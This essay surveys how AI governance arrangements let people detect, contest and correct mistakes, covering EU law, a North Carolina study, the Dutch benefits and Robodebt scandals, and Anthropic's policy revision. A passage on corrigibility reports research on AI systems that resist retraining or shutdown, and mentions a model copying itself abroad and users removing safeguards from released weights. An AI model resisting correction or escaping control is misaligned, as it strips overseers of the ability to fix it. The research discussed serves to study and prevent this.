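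The three simplified arrangements differ in who can challenge a decision. Under licensing (L), a developer whose model the agency refuses would normally be able to appeal, while people who fear harm from an approved model might not. If the agency can be sued only over refusals, it has a reason to approve models. Under disclosure (D), a published safety plan gives outsiders commitments to hold the developer to, but they still need someone to enforce them. California's SB 53, for example, leaves it to the Attorney General to seek penalties. Under self-governance (S), people complain to the company that made the decision, and any independent panel exists only as long as the company wants it. Twitter, for example, dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner.

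### European rights to explanation and challenge

The best-known legal right to challenge an automated decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It bars decisions with legal or similarly significant effects from being based solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. The organization normally has a month to respond, and the human who reconsiders the decision can be its own employee. If she is still dissatisfied, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

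The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR once seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 is also limited to protecting people in disputes over their own data. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) notes that the GDPR was not designed as a general tool for the public interest.

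The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that a company could then justify automation simply by designing its service around it (Vorniceanu, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the change. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks on a final text have to wait until the European Parliament agrees on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

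Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask the organization using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system's use must be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Safety components of infrastructure such as roads and power supply are exempt. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with a system's help. But it only entitles people to an explanation, so they have to rely on another law to get the decision changed.

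Article 86 seems to have taken effect on August 2, 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply, but few people are likely to get much out of it until the rules it depends on also apply. The July amendment postponed the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk, require developers to give users the information they need for an explanation, and require users to tell people that such a system is involved. For systems on the list, these rules apply only from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

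### An agency's duty and a person's right

An official can have a duty to tell people about AI without anyone having a right to be told. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, between April and September 2026, five before the state released its AI roadmap in July and four after. They also analyzed 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of the other 18. Language models sorted the passages by theme, but the researchers judged which provisions were binding.

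North Carolina gave state officials ways to track government AI before it gave the public any way to challenge it. A framework issued in August 2025 requires state agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to monitor and audit them. An executive order a month later required each cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. The framework also requires agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but by its own terms creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone, its managers can object, but that person cannot use the framework to enforce the requirement.

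The researchers found no rule in force that gives people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision by the state. The roadmap's 25 recommendations each have an owner and a date, but they are only advice. They include a channel for public feedback by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits eligibility by March 2027. A person refused public assistance can still use the general appeals process, which runs from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to court. But if she doesn't know AI was involved, she has little reason to ask whether it made the mistake.

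The explanation is partly legal. A governor can order an inventory alone, but an enforceable right usually requires legislation. Two bills with enforcement provisions have not moved in the legislature since 2025. Existing offices can also handle inventories, whereas a complaints process needs new staff and authority. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

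The only AI-specific remedy already in force applies to AI-generated sexual images, where there is an identifiable offender and a victim. For harms from the state's own systems, the documents contain only recommendations.

The study's title comes from Amartya Sen, who distinguishes two Sanskrit words for justice in *The Idea of Justice*. *Niti* concerns proper rules and institutions, and *nyaya* concerns what happens to people under them. Sen uses the old Indian image of a "justice of the fish", in which big fish freely eat small ones. A society that works this way lacks *nyaya*, however well designed its institutions are.

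By this standard, North Carolina's duty to give notice is *niti*. A direct test of *nyaya* would check whether people wrongly denied benefits by an AI system eventually receive them, but nobody can observe that while officials are still writing the policy. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore assess the available recourse instead, asking who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain and who has authority to correct the harm. Evaluators can agree on the answers even if they expect very different results from the policy.

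The weakness of this substitute is that a right of appeal is itself a rule, and so part of *niti*. The researchers acknowledge that they identified preconditions for protection and did not interview residents. Their findings show what North Carolinians can invoke, but not how often doing so would help.

They also describe a risk they call legitimacy before protection, in which inventories and a published roadmap could build so much trust that legislators consider the problem solved. The researchers do not claim that this has happened. They say the worry will prove justified if officials cite the roadmap as a reason to wait, but that visibility will have been a first step if the 2027 legislature passes bills matching the recommendations.

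Rights to challenge decisions vary in strength among other governments. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give notice of AI use and offer an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the appeal requirement but dropped the notice requirement. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review. The law is harder to withdraw than a memorandum, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

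### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Parents in the Netherlands had the formal rights that North Carolina's framework lacks, but these did not protect them. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment of childcare benefits, often demanding tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefit. From 2013, a self-learning algorithm also scored applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The officials who checked high-scoring applications could not see the reasons for the score.

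Parents could object to the tax authority, then appeal to a court, and then to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. In practice, several conditions of contestability were not met. Many parents never learned what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received largely blacked-out pages. The authority often took far longer to answer objections than the law allowed, and it withheld relevant documents from judges.

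The Council of State was independent and could overturn decisions, but for years it held that the law required the authority to reclaim the full amount. A parent could therefore prove that her error was trivial and still lose. In October 2019 the court held instead that the authority could take proportionality into account. It later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Collective pressure broke the pattern. A lawyer who represented many of the families saw how similar their cases were, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the courts were partly responsible. The government resigned a month later.

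The share of wrong decisions that are corrected on appeal is a better measure than whether recourse is available, a test on which the Dutch arrangement would have scored high. Suppose auditors re-examine 200 randomly chosen decisions and find 20 wrong ones. If only 2 of those 20 had been corrected on appeal, the appeals process is correcting about 10% of mistakes. The auditors also need to be free to report that a rule is producing absurd results, because auditors who applied the courts' strict reading would have missed most of the Dutch errors.

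### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

People may also value an appeal because it makes a decision feel fair. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an online experiment on algorithmic loan decisions with 267 participants. The researchers varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, whether applicants could appeal, and how much was at stake. The option to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations improved people's ratings of how fairly the process informed them. Human oversight had no detectable effect, although a later study in the same dissertation found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer.

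An earlier experiment on social media moderation, by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020), had a different result. It compared several forms of appeal with a version that had none. None of the forms made people rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to criticize the goals of moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. This may help explain the result, since an appeal against one decision does little for someone who objects to the rule behind it.

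Both experiments measured perceptions, so neither shows whether appeals correct mistakes. A bank could offer an appeal that never succeeds and still seem fairer to applicants who haven't tried it.

### People who do not complain

Judging an arrangement by how well people can challenge its decisions is a problem because some people are much better at complaining than others. Suppose an agency's AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 well-off applicants and 1,000 poor ones. If 60% of the well-off applicants and 10% of the poor ones appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed, the agency corrects 480 mistakes for the well-off and 80 for the poor. It may also conclude that the system treats well-off people worse, since most of the successful appeals come from them.

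Help with complaints makes it easier for people to challenge decisions. In interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest a decision depends on cooperation with officials and third parties. A legal aid office or a tenants' union can greatly help someone who would never write an appeal alone. Agencies can also recheck a random sample of refusals, so that some people get a second look without asking for one.

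Inequality also affects who gets to challenge the rules. One member of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that nobody represented communities that might oppose data centers or suffer most from them. Another said they heard more from vendors than from constituents.

Some harms are spread so thinly that each person has little reason to complain. If a pricing algorithm overcharges 10 million people by $2 each, the total loss is $20 million, but recovering $2 isn't worth a day of anyone's time. Group actions are meant for such cases, although courts often make them difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users over secret tracking, because compensation would have required evidence about each person's case. Cohen and Suzor add that low expected damages discourage lawyers from taking such cases.

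A public advocate could also challenge AI decisions without waiting for a victim to come forward. Many US states already pay a similar office to argue for households when a utility wants to raise its prices. It is hard to decide what the advocate should argue, because safety campaigners, civil libertarians and start-up founders would each give it different instructions. It is safer to let the advocate bring cases but not decide them, and to let other groups bring cases too. These measures still don't give a say to those who can never complain or instruct a lawyer, such as people not yet born.

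Critics object that campaign groups appoint themselves to speak for the public and often work with profit-seeking law firms. Verfassungsblog concedes this but replies that all AI governance tools have drawbacks and work best in combination. Clear limits on standing also help. Cohen and Suzor favor objective criteria over invitations, so that officials can exclude groups acting in bad faith but can't pick the critics they like. Article 80 of the GDPR takes this approach by letting people authorize a nonprofit body to complain for them if it has public-interest aims and works in data protection.

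### Appeals as obstruction

When decisions are easy to challenge, people can use challenges to block them. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to challenge the approval of a rival's model, and the challenge automatically delays release by six months. If the delay is worth $50 million to the company, it gains by filing even with no chance of winning. When an agency orders a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, the developer has the same incentive to appeal if it can keep selling the model in the meantime.

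The usual remedy is to separate the right to appeal a decision from the right to delay it. Everyone with standing can bring a case, but the decision stays in force unless the challenger persuades a judge that the case is serious and that waiting would do less harm than going ahead. This removes most of the incentive to bring a hopeless appeal. It works less well when people deeply disagree about the danger, because the judge must then quickly take a view on the question that divides them.

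Lawmakers can also let officials reject abusive complaints. Under the Council's proposed changes to the GDPR, an organization could treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). For example, someone might send a flood of nearly identical requests only to cause harm. The requirement to prove intention is important because a Dutch parent who wrote ten times after getting no answer would have looked much like a nuisance to the office.

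## Correction: whether a mistake can be undone

Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, proposed that political philosophy ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, instead of who should rule, its main question since Plato. His answer was a constitution that lets a majority vote the government out. He favored majority voting because nobody had found a better way to remove a bad government, not because he thought majorities were usually right. He had argued in *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987) that the threat of removal is useful even when nobody carries it out, because a government that voters can dismiss has a strong incentive to keep them content.

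The 2026 dispute over whether a federal agency or an industry-funded body should regulate AI was about Popper's old question of who should rule. His new question applies to either body: who can overrule or replace it after a bad decision, and how soon? Popper disliked coalition governments because voters cannot tell which party to blame. An AI regime that divides responsibility among a developer, an auditor and an agency could have the same problem.

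The newsletter writer Samuel Kuypers points out that avoiding violence is only a minimum, since a peaceful system can still be slow, wasteful or badly informed. Anyone comparing AI regimes therefore needs to know how long correction takes and how much of the harm it undoes.

### Five grades of correction

Correction can happen at several levels, from switching off a system to removing the people who approved it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged annual income to claim back benefits, eventually went through most of these levels.

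| Grade | What it does | In the Robodebt case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Prevents new harm | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 |
| Reverse | Restores what people had before | It cancelled debts and refunded payments from 2020 |
| Compensate | Pays for losses that a refund doesn't cover | It settled with claimants in 2020 and again in 2025 |
| Change the rule | Makes a repeat less likely | A Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023 |
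| Replace the rule-maker | Puts someone else in charge | Voters removed the government in 2022, though not only because of Robodebt |

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. After the first tribunal ruling against averaging, the government took more than two and a half years to stop using it. In May 2020, the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. The settlement later that year added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Some claimants waited up to ten years for full redress. Money could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

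An arrangement can do well at one grade of correction and badly at another. For example, the US Commerce Department quickly reversed its June restrictions on Anthropic's models but published no standard for the next developer.

### Correcting an institution and correcting an AI system

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases a definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button and has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button or to get them to press it. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it does its ordinary job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition against getting people to press the button, because it may be good for an agent to encourage a shutdown if its actions would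 otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that corrigibility is hard to achieve because an AI that has only partly learned the intended goal often has a reason to avoid further training. Suppose developers want a scheduling assistant to save people time, but so far it has learned to fill their calendars. Retraining would lead to emptier calendars, a worse result under its current goal. Hudson proposes having the AI choose actions by the reward it predicts on the assumption that it can block updates without losing any reward, so that it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method produced corrigible behavior in simple simulated worlds and, when applied through the prompt, in language models.

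Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, extends the term to institutions by asking whether outside bodies have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system. Either property can exist without the other. A model might shut down whenever its developer tells it to, in a country where nobody can make the developer give that order. An agency might also have full legal power over a model that has already copied itself to another country. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) adds that overriding a system must not require abilities that the overseers lack.

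*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a model can be corrigible without being beneficial, and beneficial without being corrigible. A perfectly obedient model would accept a harmful change as readily as a good one, so it still matters who may order changes and who can overrule them.

### More mistakes or slower repairs

A simple model shows how an arrangement that makes more mistakes can still do less harm. If an arrangement makes N mistakes a year, and each does harm h per month for the T months until someone corrects it, the yearly loss is

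L = N × h × T

Suppose regime A reviews everything carefully. It makes 2 mistakes a year but takes 12 months to correct each one. Regime B makes 5 mistakes a year and corrects each after 3 months. If an uncorrected mistake does 10 units of harm a month, a year's mistakes do 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 units of harm under A and 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 under B. B is better even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

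Now suppose each mistake also has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 10,000. That adds an expected loss of 100 per mistake, however quickly anyone corrects it.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before correction | 240 | **150** |
| Expected irreversible loss | **200** | 500 |
| Total | **440** | 650 |

The order reverses, and B cannot regain the lead by correcting mistakes faster, because even if it corrected every one instantly, its expected loss would still be 500. It would have to make fewer mistakes or make each one less likely to cause permanent harm.

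The two regimes tie when the chance of irreversible loss is 0.3% per mistake. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should choose B, and someone who puts it at 1% should choose A, even if they agree on every other number. People may need a long time to learn from experience which regime is better. B makes 50 mistakes in ten years, and even if the chance is 1% per mistake, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding any irreversible loss. It would then have lost 1,500, compared with at least 2,400 for A, and people would probably conclude that B was the better regime.

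The timing of irreversible harm also matters. The calculation above assumes that the harm occurs before anyone can react. Suppose instead that the danger lasts as long as the mistake does, with a 0.1% chance of disaster each month. Each month that a mistake goes uncorrected then adds an expected loss of 20, half of it from the risk of disaster. A's two mistakes last 24 months in total and B's five last 15, so A's expected loss is 480 and B's is 300. Prevention must come before correction when a mistake can do great and permanent harm at once, but correcting mistakes quickly can prevent such harm when it takes time to develop.

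The model leaves out losses caused by prevention, so if A's careful reviews also delay useful products, an evaluator should add that loss to A's total. The model also assumes that B's fast repairs actually fix the mistakes. If we count only how soon a regime acts, one that hurriedly replaces one mistake with another will seem to correct mistakes quickly.

### Releases that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can copy them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It is no longer officially available, but copies still circulate widely. Users who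 have a model's weights can also easily remove its safeguards.

Transformer criticized the Chinese company DeepSeek for publishing the weights of a new model in December 2025 with no sign that it had tested the model's safety. According to the article, this model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful, and published weights can be useful to researchers and small companies. The case for prevention depends on how likely permanent harm is and how large it would be.

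Whether a mistake can be undone affects the choice between licensing (L) and disclosure (D). Responding to problems after release, as under D, may be good enough if the developer can still withdraw the model. For a dangerous model with published weights, the response would come too late. A mixed arrangement could therefore require a license only for publishing the weights of very capable models, and rely on disclosure for the rest. However, hosted models can also do permanent harm before the developer withdraws them, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

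### Recalls and changes approved in advance

US medical-device regulation tries to prevent mistakes and provides several ways to correct them. By early 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to Rost. The agency can order recalls, require new labels or withdraw an authorization. Hospitals don't always have to return a recalled device, because the manufacturer can often repair its software in place.

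Requiring full approval for every repair would slow correction. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might describe retraining the software on images from new scanners and set the accuracy the new version must reach. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. To make the software detect tumors too, the company has to apply again.

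In the model above, such plans reduce T without giving up review. But they work only for changes that someone has foreseen, and a weak test would let bad updates through. Rost also finds that the FDA's monitoring after authorization is weaker than its review beforehand and depends heavily on manufacturers reporting their own problems. Staff cuts of about 15% have strained the agency further. As of Rost's survey in April 2026, the FDA had not authorized any device based on generative AI, so these plans remain untested for models that people use for thousands of purposes their developers never listed.

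### Breaches that inspectors found

People who want an international body to inspect AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. But as Rost points out, finding a breach has often not led to a remedy. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations and more than two decades into the wider dispute.

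The IAEA can't make a state comply. Its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. The agreement that gives inspectors wider access is voluntary. A country can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with about three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006, and a 2015 agreement limited its nuclear program until the United States withdrew in 2018. Peaceful correction was therefore possible, but it did not last. On June 13, 2025, the day after the IAEA board's resolution, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The attack was a correction by force, which Popper wanted institutions to make unnecessary.

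An AI inspectorate without the power to act on its findings would have the same weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, but when Rost assessed it, the institute could not order changes to a model or block its release. It depended on companies' willingness to cooperate.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A rule that is easy to change is also easy to weaken. Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks originally committed the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous capability, and to pause development if it couldn't do so in time. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped the commitment to pause.

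The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models but cannot yet make a strong case that they are safe. It makes a similar promise for cases where every competitor with such models has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The policy also introduces risk reports every three to six months and public, nonbinding goals for safety work.

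Anthropic (2026) gave competition as the main reason for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company had also found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high either. It added that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

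Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule about correction can therefore make detection worse.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had defended flexible commitments before he joined Anthropic. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared them to an early version of a product, to be tried out and then improved. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve open questions. Anthropic does well by the first measure, since it published three more versions by the end of May. But that measure counts a revision that removes a safeguard the same as one that repairs a fault.

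Critics object more to Anthropic breaking its old commitments than to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those commitments and that breaking them made future cooperation harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Habryka nevertheless thinks that policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

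Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not. The policy's escape clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version extended it to cases where a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", rather than hard to change any policy. That is a sensible aim, but under self-governance (S) the company itself judges whether its reasons are good.

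Chris Painter, who directs the testing group METR, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed thresholds can move a long way in small steps, none of which seems alarming, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. An earlier change gives this worry some support. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released a model under the third level in May 2025 without keeping the promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old system. The company's main list of versions did not clearly mention the change, although a document linked from the same page did.

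Williams and Freund were also worried at first. They argue that a pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead would get less attention. They still conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

Nine months later, on November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic could still pause after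 dropping the commitment, but because it chose this delay, the delay doesn't show whether it would pause when it no longer wanted to, which is when a commitment matters most. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company can check the dates, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

### What to make hard to change

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority. It protects good safeguards from temporary pressure, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. An entrenched threshold for dangerous models could easily be out of date within a year.

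Popper's theory suggests entrenching the means of correction and leaving most other rules open to revision. He thought majorities should decide ordinary policy, but that no majority should be able to abolish the rules that let people dismiss a government. For AI, legislators could make it easy to revise capability thresholds and test methods, but hard to abolish incident reports, independent appeals or the power to halt a system. People could then still discover and reverse a bad revision. A civil libertarian may object that an agency's power to halt systems is itself the mistake, and people with opposed values may disagree about what counts as a mistake. It would help to also entrench a court's power to review the agency.

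How easily a safeguard can be removed also depends on whether it is a company commitment, an executive order or a statute. Anthropic gave up its commitment largely because competitors had not made the same one, a problem that a law binding every developer would reduce. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues that self-regulation is not enough and describes the November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But governments can remove safeguards too. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025, though a statute would have been harder to repeal.

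A waiting period is a milder form of entrenchment. Suppose a developer must announce the removal of a safeguard six months ahead, so that outsiders can object. If the safeguard is useless and wastes 10 units a month, waiting loses 60 units. If removing it would create a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units, stopping the removal saves an expected 100. Even if outsiders stop every bad removal and no good ones, the wait is worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of proposed removals are bad. For someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 86%, so they could reasonably want a much shorter wait, or none.

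## Whether people with opposed values can share procedural criteria

A safety campaigner and a start-up founder may disagree about nearly every decision an AI regulator makes and still both want its mistakes found and put right. The argument that they should has two premises:

1. Each of them may be wrong, or may lose power to someone who is.
2. An arrangement that reveals and reverses mistakes serves each of them by her own standards. The campaigner can use it against a careless approval, and the founder against a needless refusal.

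If both premises hold, both people have a reason to favor strong detection, contestability and correction, even if they never agree on what AI policy should achieve.

Other reasons can outweigh this one, though, and two people who value the same three capacities may weigh them differently. Their agreement could also be spurious in Mongin's sense if each supports an appeals court only because she expects to win every case there.

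### Dewey and later pragmatists

The American philosopher John Dewey treated political principles as hypotheses about how people could live well together. Fuerstein (2019), in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, retells Dewey's example of freedom. In the late 18th century, when the main threat was an overbearing monarch, it made sense to understand freedom as being left alone. During the 19th century, the need to survive in a market came to limit many people more than monarchs did, and progressives proposed redistribution and regulation as a new hypothesis. Either idea could stop working, so supporters of both had reason to want elections, civil liberties and open debate, which let dissatisfied people report problems.

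Elizabeth Anderson developed this view in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She stresses that dissent has to continue after a vote, because the majority learns how its decision is working from the people who live with it. One example is community forestry in South Asia, where village groups often left women out of decisions, although women gathered much of the firewood and fodder and knew things about the forest that the men did not.

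In *The Priority of Democracy* (2011), Jack Knight and James Johnson apply the argument to the choice of institutions. They accept that markets, courts or expert agencies may handle particular tasks better than a vote would. But each of these works well only under certain conditions, and people with opposed interests need a way to check whether those conditions still hold. They assign this check to democracy, partly because its procedures also let people challenge democracy itself. On this view, a legislature could hand AI licensing to an agency as long as it could still monitor the agency's performance and take licensing back.

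Many democratic theorists reject arguments of this kind. In *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, Festenstein says that followers of Hannah Arendt and of Rawls are skeptical because they want to keep politics separate from the pursuit of truth.

### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues look for common ground without asking anyone to give up their values. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive this century, and ask how that should change what each evaluator wants. Suppose an evaluator now gives a goal such as economic equality an emphasis of X. In the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, she should give it the emphasis

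f_Y(X)

where f is a fairly simple function that applies to many starting views. It might add the same amount to everyone's X, for example. In mathematics, a vector field has an arrow at every point, like a wind map. Here the points are political outlooks, and the arrows show which way the new circumstances push each one.

The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence affected every ideology differently, f would be just a list with one entry per ideology. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude shifts that nobody would want everyone to make. If AI gave each of two countries more reason to attack the other, there would be a pattern, but neither country would welcome the advice that both should attack more. The shifts they do recommend fall under four headings:

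| Heading | What superintelligence changes | What deserves more emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Larger gains, larger dangers, more ways for cooperation to fail | Timely progress, safety, the ability to stabilize the world in an emergency, an orderly transition |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, nobody knows who will come out ahead, and wealth may be immense | A share of the benefits for everyone, some resources for causes that are cheap to satisfy, continuity |
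| Population | Digital minds may matter morally and may be easy to copy | Preventing their mistreatment, coordinating the creation of new ones |
| Process | Unfamiliar technical questions, a fast pace, old norms that stop working | Wisdom and technical understanding, speed, adaptability |

In some cases the shift brings opposed views closer together. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only a little about animals. In a poor society she may allow factory farming. If the society becomes rich enough, protecting animals costs almost nothing relative to its wealth, and she bans factory farming, as someone who cared a great deal about animals would. Only a planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never ban it.

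More often, people still disagree after an argument moves them in the same direction. Suppose the campaigner would normally want six months of review for a risky product and the founder would want none. Both conclude that powerful AI calls for three more months, so the campaigner now wants nine months and the founder wants three. If the law requires no review, both will support introducing three months of it. If the law already requires six, the campaigner will want to lengthen the review and the founder will want to shorten it.

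The recommendations on process support only some procedural criteria. Adaptability is close to correction, but Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to make constitutional changes quickly, which could weaken appeals and entrenched safeguards. Stabilizing the world in an emergency might take intensive global surveillance or a single power that nobody can challenge, and a civil libertarian could see either as the hardest mistake to reverse. Bostrom and colleagues do mention another option, which is to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up.

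### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill looks for common ground in what a society would need whatever its goals. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) uses the title word for an intermediate stage at which a society is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will help.

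MacAskill contrasts this idea with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found past utopias appalling. The other approach, which Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once, because it gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

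Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests similar goods for a whole society:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values and realize them, and organize debate so that better arguments win over time. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

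The campaigner and the founder could both accept the whole list and still disagree about speed. A fast regime may bring abundance sooner, and a slow one may lower the risk of catastrophe. The list doesn't assign weights to these two goods, so it can't settle whether to speed up or slow down, and neither can piecemeal engineering. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details to later essays. For now, it is most useful for rejecting arrangements that do badly on nearly everything, such as one that lets a single company concentrate power while making a catastrophe more likely.

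Agreement on such goods may also be temporary. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people now agree on goods like health and wealth largely because these are useful for many purposes. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences would both want to cure malaria. Once these goods are plentiful, the first may want to turn life into something like constant bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second may find worthless.

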